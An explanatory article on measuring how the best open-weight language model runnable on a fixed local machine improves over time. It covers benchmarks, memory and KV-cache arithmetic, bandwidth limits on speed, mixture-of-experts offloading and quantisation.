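# How the best open-weight AI model that runs on a fixed local machine improves over time

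## What does it mean to follow the best model on a fixed machine?

A language model is a computer program that continues text. It handles text as a string of tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The program uses the tokens so far to calculate a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the string and repeats the calculation. The calculation uses a very large set of stored numbers, called parameters or weights, which a developer sets by training the model. During training, the program predicts the next token throughout an enormous body of text, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the right token a little more probable. The weights stop changing when training ends. The finished model is a file of weights, often many billions of them, and a fairly short piece of software that uses it.

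Some developers keep that file on their own servers and sell access to it, while others publish it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy report, defines "open-weight" models as those whose parameters anyone may freely download and adapt, and notes that nobody can recall them after release. The developer may still keep the training data and code secret. According to an OECD article, *Balancing innovation transparency and risk in open weight models*, more than half of all commercially available foundation models (large general-purpose models) in 2025 were open-weight.

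Running a model locally means loading its weights into the memory of one's own computer and doing the computation there, without going through a provider or paying per token. The weights have to fit in the computer's memory, and the processor has to get through them fast enough to produce text at a tolerable speed. These limits stay the same until the owner buys new parts, while new models keep being released.

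*The LLM Time Machine*, an enthusiast's web page, gives an example using a single laptop with 128 GB of memory. Its choice for September 2024 is Qwen 2.5 72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba with 72 billion parameters, which scores 71% on a broad multiple-choice exam and produces about 8 tokens a second. Its choice for April 2026 is Qwen 3.6 27B, which is little more than a third of the size but scores 86% and produces an estimated 22 tokens a second. Comparing two flagship models from one company gives only anecdotal evidence of improvement, and measuring the improvement properly requires defining it first.

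### The best local model as a quantity

Let H be a particular machine and t a date. Let R(t) be the set of all open-weight models released by that date, and S(m) the score of model m on some chosen test. Then state the running conditions: how much memory the model may use, the minimum speed in tokens per second, and the context length, meaning how many tokens the model must be able to take into account at once. The score of the best local model is

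B(H, t) = max { S(m) : m is in R(t), and m runs on H under the stated conditions }.

A compressed copy of a model counts here as a separate model with its own score, because compression saves memory but somewhat reduces quality.

In an invented example, a machine has a graphics card with 24 GB of memory. The owner requires that the model fit in 22 GB of that memory with a context of 8,000 tokens, and write at least 10 tokens a second. Five models come out in one year.

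| Month | Model | Memory needed | Speed on this machine | Score | Runs under the conditions? | B after the release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Ash | 9 GB | 70 tokens/s | 40 | yes | 40 |
| March | Birch | 19 GB | 30 tokens/s | 52 | yes | 52 |
| May | Cedar | 60 GB | 2 tokens/s | 71 | no | 52 |
| August | Elm | 16 GB | 35 tokens/s | 49 | yes | 52 |
| November | Fir | 18 GB | 32 tokens/s | 58 | yes | 58 |

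Plotted over the year, B rises in steps. Cedar is the strongest model on the list, but it doesn't raise B because it doesn't fit on the machine. Elm fits, but B stays the same because the owner still has Birch on disk and keeps using it.

The staircase has no downward steps because every model that was available in March is still available in August. The set of usable models can only grow. Here, "ratchet" means that the best available score can rise with a new release but cannot fall. This holds only if someone has kept the model file and the software that runs it, and if the test gives the same file the same score on both dates.

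By definition, B never falls, so the absence of falls is not evidence of progress. If every developer stopped publishing weights tomorrow, B would stay flat forever and still never fall. Only data on actual releases can show how often B rises and by how much. It may stay flat for a year and then gain ten points in a week.

Estimates of B from real data also tend to be too low, because B is defined as a maximum over all models and testers evaluate only some of them. In August 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, published the closest thing to a measurement of B, for the best gaming graphics card at the time. It had to leave out some potentially significant models because nobody had scored them. Any published value is therefore a lower bound on the true one, and testing an old model later can raise the curve for past dates.

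### What has to stay fixed

A comparison between two dates says something about models only if the machine, the running conditions and the test are the same on both.

Of the things to hold fixed, the machine is the easiest to overlook. Epoch AI counted models of up to 28 billion parameters while Nvidia's RTX 4090 was the top consumer card, and raised the cap to 40 billion when the RTX 5090, which has more memory, replaced it. The change suits Epoch AI's question of how soon frontier performance reaches consumer hardware, since Epoch AI names better graphics cards as one of the reasons it does. But it overstates the gain for someone who still owns the older card. In Epoch AI's list, the best score on GPQA Diamond, a hard science exam, is 74% among models under the higher cap and 68.9% under the lower one, so about five points of the apparent progress require a new card.

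Changing the running conditions can change B even when no new model is released. In the toy example, suppose that in December the owner decides to accept 2 tokens a second and lets a model spill over into the computer's ordinary memory. Cedar now qualifies, and B jumps from 58 to 71 in a month. When the owner restores the old rule, B drops back to 58, although it is supposed never to fall. Changing the context length can have the same effect, since a longer text takes up memory that the weights could have used. Epoch AI assumed 8,000 tokens, with 4-bit weights (a common level of compression) and everything held on the card, but warned that some reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps, average answers of 20,000 tokens. The minimum speed is only a pass mark, so B does not rise when a new model ties the old best score at three times the speed, even though that is a real gain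 for its user.

Tests also change, even when the model does not. In August 2026 the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that Qwen 3.8 27B had scored 52 on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. In November, Mistral Large 4 scored 26.0 on an index of the same name. Comparing the two scores can't show which model is better, because the firm had replaced much of the index in between. Raschka, who keeps a public gallery of model designs, therefore stores scores from different versions of the index in separate fields (*AA Intelligence Index*).

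Human judges are even less consistent when asked only whether an answer is good enough. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million blind votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. The share of voters who called both answers bad averaged 17.1%, and for the same pair it rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Individual voters also gave this verdict more often over time, so changes in who voted cannot explain the whole increase. In 2024, when most of the votes came in, the share of decisive votes that went to the stronger model showed no trend. Comparisons between models are much less affected by this drift than verdicts of "good" and "bad". An owner may sincerely feel that last year's download has got worse, even though the file is the same.

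### Quantities that are easy to confuse with it

The best open-weight model of any size is what B would be on a machine without limits. It can never be lower than B(H, t), but the gap between them varies. On Willison's figures, the gap was very small in August 2026, when Qwen 3.8 27B scored one point below GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, open models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters that no ordinary home computer can hold. This comparison covers only one index in one month. Headlines about open models catching up are usually about the largest models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an average lag of four months behind closed models since January 2026, but this figure is for the most capable open models, whatever hardware they need.

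A fall in the price of a provider's tokens doesn't change what a fixed machine can run. If a provider halves the price of Cedar, the owner of the 24 GB card still can't run anything new. The best score available from a provider can also fall suddenly, unlike the best score on a fixed machine, because hosted models can change or disappear. Chen and colleagues cite earlier research that compared ChatGPT's underlying model in March 2023 with its successor three months later and found clear differences in behaviour, although the service kept its name. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) put Claude Fable 5, a hosted model from Anthropic, at the top of the most heavily weighted test in its index, but noted that the model was "not currently available for use".

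Hardware progress is the hardest to separate out, because most people change their models and their machines over the same few years. *Intelligence per Watt* (2025) found that local models did at least as well as frontier models on 23.2% of single-turn chat and reasoning queries in 2023 and 71.3% in 2025, a rise by a factor of 3.1. Accuracy per watt rose by a factor of 5.3 over the same period, because both models and chips improved. Dividing 5.3 by 3.1 leaves a factor of roughly 1.7 for everything apart from accuracy, chiefly the hardware. A person who kept the 2023 machine gets none of the gain from newer chips.

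### The kinds of score

The definition leaves S(m) open, and the choice matters, because the scores in common use have different units and go wrong in different ways.

The simplest measure is accuracy, the percentage of questions that a model answers correctly. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each, so guessing earns about 25% and each question is worth about half a percentage point. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, experts with doctorates reach 65%, and skilled non-experts with web access reach 34%. Some weak models score below the guessing rate, such as Mistral 7B, from 2023, which has 18% on Epoch AI's list. Epoch AI attributes such results to formatting, since a model gets no credit for an answer that isn't in the required form. An early model's low score can therefore reflect trouble following instructions as well as a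 lack of scientific knowledge.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) built *MMLU-Pro*, a broader exam of 12,032 questions in 14 subjects, from law to engineering. Most questions have ten options, which lowers the score from random guessing to about 11%. They wrote it because the leading models were clustered at 86% to 87% on its predecessor, MMLU. The best model they tested on the new version scored 72.6%.

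Exams of this kind measure progress less well over time. By October 2026 the top score on GPQA Diamond was 96.3%, and Vals AI, the testing firm that publishes the *GPQA Diamond* page, had stopped running the exam on new models. When scores are near the maximum, the steps in B get smaller even if the models improve as fast as before. Questions that have been public for years can also end up in training data, and then B goes up because models have seen the answers.

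An Elo score comes from human preferences. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, describe a website where a visitor types any prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. A statistical method, the Bradley–Terry model, then finds the set of ratings that best accounts for all the votes. On the usual Elo scale, the probability that model a beats model b is

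P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(Rₐ − R_b)/400)),

where Rₐ and R_b are the two ratings. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time, and a lead of 200 points about 76%. Only differences carry meaning, since adding 500 to every rating would leave each prediction as it was. Elo has no ceiling, and it reflects the questions people really ask. It also measures what people like, which is not always what is correct. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticises the site on other grounds, among them that some companies could test several versions in private and publish only the best result.

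Composite scores pool many tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, start from the observation that one test can only tell models apart while they are neither hopeless at it nor nearly perfect, and models pass through that range quickly. Their remedy, which became the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), borrows from the statistics of school examinations. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each model m a capability C, each test b a difficulty D and a slope α, and fits them all together from the known results so that

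expected score of m on b = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. The test's slope determines how quickly the expected score rises with capability. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a shallower slope. Moving from ECI 140 to ECI 150 raises the expected score from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. Because the sets of models given each test overlap, the method can compare two models that were never given the same test.

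The ECI's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Using one number for general ability is a simplification, but a defensible one, because models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* finds a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of tests. Two of the index's weaknesses affect B. First, Epoch AI refits the whole index as new results come in, which can change the value of a model that has not itself changed, so a staircase in ECI should take all its values from a single fit. Second, Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them to well-known tests more aggressively than other developers do, which would inflate the scores of local models in particular.

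The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (AA Index) is a weighted average of test scores. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine tests in version 5.0.1, current since November 2026, with a quarter of the weight each on knowledge work, coding, science and a general category. Most of the weight is now on practical tasks, such as producing business documents from many source files, changing code in a real project or carrying out scientific work at a command line, and exam questions play a small part. Artificial Analysis dropped MMLU-Pro from the index in January 2026 and GPQA Diamond in September. A local model can therefore excel at the older exams and still do poorly on the current index.

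## Which models fit on a given machine, and how fast do they run?

Whether a model counts towards B(H, t), the score of the best local model, depends mainly on how much memory the machine has and how fast the processor can read from it (the memory bandwidth).

### The memory budget

A graphics card that runs a language model holds three things in its own memory, known as VRAM. The weights usually take the most space. Next to them sits the KV cache, a store of intermediate results for the text so far, which saves the processor from recalculating them for every new token. The rest is overhead: working space for the software, and gaps too small to use. So

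memory needed = weights + KV cache + overhead.

Epoch AI used this sum to set the size caps in its August 2025 study. It assumed 0.54 bytes per parameter for the weights, which is typical of 4-bit compression (four bits are half a byte, and scaling factors take up the rest). It also assumed 6.6 GiB for the cache, with a context of 8,000 tokens, and 2 GiB for overhead. A gibibyte (GiB) is 2³⁰ bytes, about 7% more than a gigabyte (GB, one billion bytes).

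Nvidia sells the RTX 4090 as a 24 GB card, which Epoch AI converted to 22.37 GiB. At 0.54 bytes per parameter, the weights of a 27-billion-parameter model take up 14.6 billion bytes, or 13.6 GiB. The cache and overhead add 6.6 GiB and 2.0 GiB, for a total of 22.2 GiB, which just fits. The 32 GB RTX 5090 has 29.8 GiB. Subtracting the cache and overhead leaves 21.2 GiB, enough for 42 billion parameters, and Epoch AI states the ceiling as about 40 billion.

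In this calculation, the cache takes up nearly 30% of the smaller card's memory, so an error in estimating its size would change the ceiling substantially.

### How large the cache is

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. In an ordinary attention layer, it calculates a key and a value for each token, both of which are lists of numbers. To process a later token, it calculates a third list, the query, compares this with all the stored keys, and mixes the stored values according to how well their keys match. Each layer does this many times in parallel, in units called heads. A query is useful only once, but every later token needs the keys and values again, so the software keeps them. For a context of n tokens,

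cache = 2 × layers × KV heads × head size × bytes per number × n.

The factor of 2 is for the key and the value. "KV heads" are the heads that have their own keys and values, and the head size is the length of each key or value list.

In early models, every attention head had its own keys and values. The 33-billion-parameter version of Meta's first LLaMA, from 2023, has 60 layers, each with 52 heads of size 128. At 8-bit precision, or one byte per number, each token adds 2 × 60 × 52 × 128 = 798,720 bytes to the key-value (KV) cache, and a context of 8,192 tokens takes 6.1 GiB. Most later models use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values. Qwen3 32B, from April 2025, has 64 layers, each with only 8 KV heads of size 128. Each token adds 131,072 bytes, and the same context takes 1 GiB.

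Epoch AI describes the model behind its 6.6 GiB estimate only as "Llama-class" in depth and width, without giving layer or head counts. The estimate is close to the figure for the 2023 LLaMA and far from that for Qwen3 32B. The same is true of its 15 GiB estimate for 20,000 tokens, for which the formula gives 14.9 GiB for the old LLaMA and 2.4 GiB for Qwen3 32B. Epoch AI seems to have based its estimates on a design that developers had largely abandoned by 2025.

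Some newer models need even less memory. Raschka's *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a hybrid design in which three out of four layers use Gated DeltaNet, which keeps a small, fixed-size memory however long the text becomes. These layers retrieve earlier details less precisely than full attention does, so every fourth layer still uses attention. Hugging Face's page for *Qwen3.5 122B A7B Int4*, a compressed model of this family, lists 48 layers and 2 KV heads of size 256. If 12 of the 48 layers keep a growing cache, each token adds 12,288 bytes, and 20,000 tokens take 0.23 GiB. That is less than a tenth of what Qwen3 32B needs, although the model has almost four times as many parameters.

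### Correcting the ceilings

The conversion from 24 GB to 22.37 GiB also looks mistaken. Memory makers count in powers of two, so "24 GB" on the box of a graphics card means 24 GiB. The conversion would be right for a hard disk, because disk makers count in billions of bytes. Two test reports record more than 22.37 GiB in use on 24 GB cards. Local Model Watch's *DeepSeek-V4.1-FlashをRTX 4090 1枚で実行* (2026), a Japanese report on tests by Axel Labs, gives an RTX 4090's memory as 24.0 GiB, with 22.7 GiB in use. InsiderLLM's *Qwen 4 35B-A3B Is Here*, a hobbyist's test report from December 2026, records a peak of 22.5 GiB on an RTX 3090.

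Epoch AI's figure for the weights, 0.54 bytes per parameter, is by contrast too low for many 4-bit files, because their makers keep some layers at higher precision. The 4-bit copy of Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B that InsiderLLM used takes 22.13 GB, or 0.63 bytes per parameter. Hugging Face's *Qwen3.6 35B A3B int4 AutoRound* lists another 4-bit copy at about 21 GB, or 0.60 bytes per parameter.

The table applies these corrections one after another, with the changes adding up from row to row.

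| Assumption changed | Ceiling on a 24 GB card | Ceiling on a 32 GB card |
|---|---|---|
| None (Epoch AI's figures) | 27 billion | 42 billion |
| Use the full 24 or 32 GiB | 31 billion | 47 billion |
| Cache of 1 GiB, not 6.6 GiB | 42 billion | 58 billion |
| Weights at 0.63 bytes, not 0.54 | 36 billion | 49 billion |
| Context of 20,000 tokens, not 8,000 | 33 billion | 47 billion |

These ceilings are approximate, since the last three rows use Qwen3 32B's cache for models of every size, and a monitor plugged into the card also takes some memory. But the cache clearly has the largest effect, and it also determines how much long answers lower the ceilings. Epoch AI estimated that the average output of reasoning models was growing fivefold a year. With Epoch's 15 GiB cache for 20,000 tokens, the ceilings would fall to about 11 billion parameters on the RTX 4090 and 25 billion on the RTX 5090.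 With grouped-query attention, the longer context lowers them by only two or three billion parameters.

By the corrected arithmetic, a 32-billion-parameter model narrowly fits on a 24 GB card, so Epoch AI's 28-billion cap was too low for an RTX 4090. The scores under Epoch's two size caps differ by five points on GPQA Diamond, but the higher-scoring model, EXAONE 4.0 32B, should also run on the RTX 4090. An owner therefore doesn't need an RTX 5090 to get those points.

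Even larger models fit in practice. On InsiderLLM's RTX 3090, Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B used at most 21.2 GiB of memory with every layer on the card. The website of FriendliAI, a hosting company, has instructions for running another 4-bit copy of this model on a single 24 GB card with a context of 32,768 tokens. The long context fits easily because 30 of the model's 40 layers are DeltaNet layers.

### A limit on speed

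To write one token, the processor has to read every weight that takes part in the calculation. When a computer serves one user, the reading usually takes longer than the arithmetic. This gives an upper limit:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token.

A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. If it has 27 billion parameters at 0.63 bytes each, the GPU must read 17 GB from memory per token. Nvidia specifies a memory bandwidth of 936 GB per second for the RTX 3090, which limits the model to 55 tokens a second. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model uses only some of its parameters for each token. If 3.8 billion are active, the GPU reads about 2.4 GB per token, and the limit rises to 390 tokens a second.

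The next table gives the same limit for weights held in other kinds of memory, using nominal bandwidths.

| Where the weights are | Bandwidth | Dense, 27 billion | MoE, 3.8 billion active |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | 1,792 GB/s | 105 tokens/s | 750 tokens/s |
| RTX 4090 | 1,008 GB/s | 59 tokens/s | 420 tokens/s |
| RTX 3090 | 936 GB/s | 55 tokens/s | 390 tokens/s |
| Nvidia DGX Spark (small desktop computer) | 273 GB/s | 16 tokens/s | 114 tokens/s |
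| Ordinary RAM, two channels of DDR5-5600 | 90 GB/s | 5 tokens/s | 37 tokens/s |
| Fast solid-state drive (SSD) | 7 GB/s | 0.4 tokens/s | 3 tokens/s |

Real MoE speeds are well below the limit. InsiderLLM measured 173 tokens a second for Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B on the RTX 3090 and 127 for its successor, Qwen4-35B-A3B, released in December 2026. These speeds are about 44% and 33% of the limit. At 127 tokens a second, each token takes 7.9 milliseconds, but reading 2.4 GB at full bandwidth would take only 2.6. The remaining 5.3 go to other work, such as calculating attention and starting thousands of small operations on the card. The 2.4 GB estimate is also a little low, because the weights that compressors leave at higher precision tend to be ones that every token uses.

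A dense model should get closer to its maximum speed, because reading its weights takes up more of its time. A 27-billion-parameter dense model on the same card spends 18 milliseconds per token reading weights. If it also needed 5.3 milliseconds for other work, it would write about 43 tokens a second, more than three quarters of its maximum. This is an estimate, because the time for other work varies with the model's design.

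The formula predicts relative speeds better than absolute speeds. According to Raschka, the Chinese company StepFun reports 100 tokens a second for its Step 3.5 Flash and 33 for DeepSeek V3.2 on the same class of data-centre chips. Step 3.5 Flash has 11 billion active parameters and DeepSeek V3.2 has 37 billion, so the formula predicts that Step 3.5 Flash runs 3.4 times as fast. The reported figure is 3.0 times. The match is partly luck, because the models also differ in other ways that affect speed.

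Speculative decoding gets around the limit by having a small draft component guess the next few tokens, which the main model then checks in a single pass. According to vLLM (2026), the project behind a widely used program for running models, the main model can then produce several tokens for one pass through its weights without changing its output behaviour. The gain depends on how many guesses are right. On InsiderLLM's RTX 3090, drafting slowed Qwen4 to between 82% and 98% of its normal speed, probably because each drafted token uses its own set of experts, so checking several tokens at once means reading more weights.

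The formula applies only to writing. When a model reads a prompt, the processor can work on hundreds of tokens in each pass through the weights, so the limit becomes how fast it can do arithmetic. On the RTX 3090, Qwen4 read prompts at 4,614 tokens a second, about 36 times as fast as it wrote.

### Why an MoE model needs so much memory

Qwen4-35B-A3B keeps many more parameters in memory than it uses for any one token. *Qwen4-35B-A3B 공개* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the release, lists 40 layers, each with 256 small networks called experts. For each token, another small network, the router, picks 8 of the 256. One further expert, shared by all tokens, always runs.

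The published dimensions are enough to estimate how many parameters are active for each token. If each expert consists of three tables of 2,048 by 512 numbers, as is usual, it has 3.1 million parameters. Multiplying by 256 experts and 40 layers gives 32 billion, so nearly all of the model's 35 billion parameters are in the experts that the router chooses between. The 8 experts chosen in each layer have 1.0 billion parameters in total. Every token also uses the 2.8 billion parameters that the router doesn't choose between, which brings the active total to 3.8 billion. Park notes that *Welcome Qwen 4*, the release post on Hugging Face (merve and Yakefu, 2026), gives this figure, while the model's own documentation gives 3 billion.

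The machine still needs fast access to the unused experts. The router's choice in each layer depends on the results of the layer before, so the experts can't be identified until they are needed, and the next token will probably use different ones. If the choices were random, a passage of 100 tokens would use 96% of the experts in each layer.

The gap between total and active parameters has become very wide. Raschka's survey of releases from early 2026 includes Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters with 13 billion active, and Kimi K2.5, which has 1 trillion with 32 billion active. Qwen3-Coder-Next has 80 billion parameters and only 3 billion active, but it took 51 GB of RAM on Raschka's computer.

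Which design is better depends on whether the machine is limited by the amount of memory or by its speed. Epoch AI notes that an MoE model performs better than a dense model with the same number of active parameters, but worse than a dense model with the same total. On a graphics card with 24 GB of fast memory, a dense model therefore makes the best use of the limited space, provided the owner can accept the lower speed. On a computer with plenty of slow memory, a large dense model would fit but run very slowly, while an MoE model can fill the memory and still generate text at a reasonable pace.

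### Unified-memory computers

In Apple's Macs and Nvidia's DGX Spark, the main processor and graphics processor share one pool of memory, up to 128 GB on a DGX Spark. This memory is much larger than a gaming card's VRAM but much slower.

DeepSeek V4 Flash, a mixture-of-experts model from April 2026 with 284 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, is about the largest model that a computer with 128 GB of memory can hold. Atomic Chat's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731-GGUF* offers thirteen compressed copies of a later version, from 70 to 162 GB. A 128 GB machine can only run the smaller copies, which lose some quality.

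FriendliAI's *DeepSeek V4 Flash W4A16 FP8* reports speeds for a larger 4-bit copy split across two machines or two cards. Two DGX Sparks generate 14 to 17 tokens a second, and two RTX PRO 6000 workstation cards generate 47 to 48. Users in the Nvidia developer forum thread *DeepSeek V4 Flash* blame the Spark's limited memory bandwidth for its slow speed. The comparison partly supports them, but the workstation cards have six to seven times the bandwidth and are only about three times as fast. Exchanging data between the two halves of the model, and other work that does not depend on memory bandwidth, must account for a good part of the time.

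### Using ordinary RAM and the disk

The owner of a gaming card can also run a model too large for the card's memory by offloading, which means keeping part of the model in the computer's ordinary RAM or on its disk. This slows a dense model severely, because every token needs every weight, including those in the slower storage. Offloading slows an MoE model less, because the parameters that every token uses can stay on the card and the experts can go to RAM, where the processor reads only the few that the router picks.

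For Qwen4 at 4 bits, the experts chosen for each token take up about 0.6 GB. When InsiderLLM moved the experts of all 40 layers to RAM, VRAM use fell from 22.3 GiB to 3.5 GiB, and the model still wrote 42 tokens a second, a third of its full speed. Prompt processing slowed more, from 4,614 to 610 tokens a second, so an 8,000-token prompt would take about 12 seconds instead of about 2. On an RTX 3060, a much cheaper 12 GB card, the same model wrote 34 tokens a second with the experts of 24 layers in RAM.

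Local Model Watch reports that Axel Labs took the method much further by running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an open-weight model with 748 billion parameters and 510 GB of files, on a computer with a single RTX 4090 and a server processor. The card held 22.7 GiB, and the computer's RAM held another 468 GiB. The model averaged 43 tokens a second over 18 short requests and wrote one long piece of code, for an animated drawing of a pelican on a bicycle, at 79 tokens a second.

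These speeds are surprising but possible. According to vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, each layer has 384 experts, and each token uses 6 of them plus a shared one. Helix, a software company, puts the active parameters at 16 billion for each token the model writes and 8 billion for each token it reads. At the average size of the model's weights, 16 billion parameters take up 11 GB. The server processor can read about 460 GB per second from RAM, so the model could write at most 42 tokens a second if it wrote them one at a time and all the weights came from RAM. Keeping some weights on the card raises that limit, and so does a built-in draft component that proposes five tokens at once. Drafting works best on predictable text, which may be why the model wrote the drawing code so much faster than the short answers.

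With a prompt of 128,000 tokens, the same system took 197 seconds to produce its first token and then 3 seconds to write the rest of a short answer. Someone asking questions about long documents would notice the wait far more than the writing speed. Axel Labs has not published its software, so others can't easily repeat the test. Very few home computers have 468 GiB of RAM.

An extreme case is Colibrì, an experimental program that keeps most of the model on disk. *Colibrì proof-of-concept gains frontier-level 1.5-TB AI model* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that it runs a 1.5 TB model, slowly, with only 25 GB of RAM. The bandwidth formula gives a rough speed for such a system. GLM-5, which has 744 billion parameters and 40 billion active, would also take up 1.5 TB at 16-bit precision. Each token would need 80 GB of weights, which would take more than 11 seconds to read from a fast SSD. Keeping the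 most used weights in RAM or compressing the model would shorten this, but the system would still be far too slow for conversation.

### The lookup table in Qwen4

Besides the 35 billion parameters in its name, Qwen4-35B-A3B has a lookup table of about 20 billion, designed to sit in slow memory, and a drafting module of 2 billion. The official page from Qwen, Alibaba's model team, lists 57 billion in total.

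The table stores what the model has learned about short sequences of tokens. Kellogg (2026), in *Qwen4’s 35B is really about 55B*, explains the lookup with the phrase "New York City". When the model reaches "City", the software takes the last two tokens and the last three tokens, and applies eight fixed formulas to each group to get 16 row numbers. Each row holds 128 numbers, so the 16 rows form a list of 2,048. In its second layer, the model adds this list to its intermediate results in proportions it calculates. At 16-bit precision the whole table takes about 41 GB, but each token needs only 4 KiB of it.

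Slow memory is much less of a problem for the table than for experts, partly because the table's reads are small. The row numbers also depend only on the text, so the software can work them out as soon as it has the tokens and fetch the rows while the card is still working on the first layer.

InsiderLLM's measurements on the RTX 3090 support this. Qwen4 wrote 127 tokens a second with the 11.5 GB compressed table in RAM and 124 with it on an SSD. Moving the table to the SSD slowed prompt reading more, by 22%, because thousands of tokens a second then need rows from the drive. With the table on the card, a copy of the model compressed heavily enough to fit beside it wrote only 2.25 tokens a second, about 60 times fewer than with the table in RAM. The bandwidth formula doesn't explain such a drop, so the cause is probably in the software.

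The rest of the architecture saves memory too. Park describes ten blocks, each with three DeltaNet layers and one sparse-attention layer. The sparse layer sorts earlier tokens into groups of four, scores the groups, and computes full attention on at most 512 of them, so it compares each new token with at most about 2,000 earlier ones, however long the text is. InsiderLLM found that Qwen4's writing speed fell by only 5% when the context grew from zero to 8,000 tokens.

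The table makes it harder to say whether Qwen4 35B-A3B fits on a machine. The 4-bit download is 35.2 GB, compared with 22.1 GB for Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B. Unsloth, a company that publishes compressed models, tells users in its guide *Qwen4 35B-A3B* to keep the table on an SSD and leave it out of their memory budget. Without the table, the 4-bit versions take up 20.5 to 24.7 GB. Park describes another set-up, in which the model runs on a 32 GB RTX 5090 but also needs about 25 GiB of RAM. Epoch AI's rule admits only models whose full weights fit in VRAM, so Qwen4 would not qualify on either card at 4 bits, although it runs well on both.

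RAM can also run short. InsiderLLM's RTX 3060 machine has 32 GB of RAM and was already using it for experts. With the table in RAM too, generation started at 7 tokens a second and never reached the 25 tokens a second that the machine produced with the table on its SSD.

### Describing the machine in full

The size of model a machine can run depends on its RAM as well as its graphics card. An RTX 4090 can run models of up to about 35 billion parameters entirely in its VRAM, and it has run a 748-billion-parameter model in a machine with enough system RAM. Adding RAM therefore counts as a hardware change, just as replacing the card does.

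A definition of "fixed hardware" therefore has to specify the amount and speed of the RAM and disk as well as the graphics card. It also needs the minimum writing speed from the definition of B, because without one a computer with 25 GB of RAM and a large disk could run almost any open-weight model. At 11 seconds per token, a 20,000-token answer would take more than two and a half days. Offloading also slows the reading of prompts so much that it is useful to limit the wait for the first token. A complete description might specify an RTX 4090, 64 GB of dual-channel DDR5 RAM, a 2 TB SSD, a context of 20,000 tokens, at least 10 tokens a second, and no more than a minute before the first token.

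## How much quality does quantisation cost?

A 35-billion-parameter model fits on a 24 GB graphics card only because its file stores each parameter in 4 or 5 bits. Developers usually train models in a 16-bit format, BF16, in which the same model would take up 70 GB. Quantisation replaces the 16-bit numbers with shorter codes, which changes the model slightly. At 4 bits the model is usually almost as good as the original, and at 2 bits it is often much worse. In between, the loss of quality depends heavily on the method and the task.

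### Rounding one block of weights

A 4-bit code can take only 16 values, such as the whole numbers from −8 to 7. Quantisation software therefore divides the weights into small blocks and gives each block a scale, s, which sets the distance between the 16 allowed values. For each weight w, it stores the code

q = w / s, rounded to the nearest whole number from −8 to 7.

When the model runs, the software restores the weight as s × q. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) describes this scheme as Q4_0, an older, simple 4-bit format in llama.cpp, which is a popular program for running models on home computers.

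Take a block of eight weights, the largest of which is 0.70. If 0.70 gets the code 7, the scale is 0.10.

| Weight | 0.12 | −0.33 | 0.07 | 0.70 | −0.21 | 0.02 | −0.56 | 0.28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 1 | −3 | 1 | 7 | −2 | 0 | −6 | 3 |
| Restored | 0.10 | −0.30 | 0.10 | 0.70 | −0.20 | 0.00 | −0.60 | 0.30 |
| Error | −0.02 | +0.03 | +0.03 | 0.00 | +0.01 | −0.02 | −0.04 | +0.02 |

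Each error here is at most half a step, or 0.05. The root-mean-square error is 0.024, about 7% of the root-mean-square size of the weights. Adding a bit would roughly halve the step, which halves the typical error and cuts the squared error to a quarter.

The eight codes take 32 bits, and if the block's scale is a 16-bit number, the total is 48 bits, or 6 bits per weight. Real formats share each scale among more weights. Q4_0 uses blocks of 32, which brings the average down to 4.5 bits. Whole files average more, since some layers stay at higher precision. Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model from 2024, averages 4.9 bits per weight in the common 4-bit format Q4_K_M and 4.0 in the nominally 3-bit Q3_K_M, based on the file sizes Kurt reports.

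### Outliers, and how the main methods deal with them

If the largest weight in the block were 7.0 instead of 0.70, the scale would have to rise to 1.0. Six of the other seven weights would then round to zero, and −0.56 would become −1. A single extreme weight would erase nearly all the information in its neighbours. Smaller blocks limit the damage to fewer neighbours, but need more scales.

The inputs to a layer, called activations, can also have outliers. The layer multiplies its weights by these inputs, so an error in a weight changes the layer's output more when the input is large. Two well-known methods, GPTQ and AWQ, therefore run sample text through the model, a step called calibration, and choose the rounding that least disturbs the layer's output. *Tetra* (Malandrino, 2026) summarises both. GPTQ rounds a layer's weights one column at a time and adjusts the remaining columns to compensate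 for each error. For example, if two inputs usually have similar values and rounding raises the first one's weight by 0.04, GPTQ can lower the second one's weight by 0.04 before rounding it, and the errors mostly cancel. AWQ rescales the inputs instead. If it doubles the weights on an important input and halves the input itself, their product stays the same, but a rounding error in those weights has half the effect on the output.

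Newer methods first multiply the weights by a random rotation, which mixes each weight with many others and so spreads an outlier's size among them. They may also choose one code for a whole group of weights instead of a separate code for each weight.

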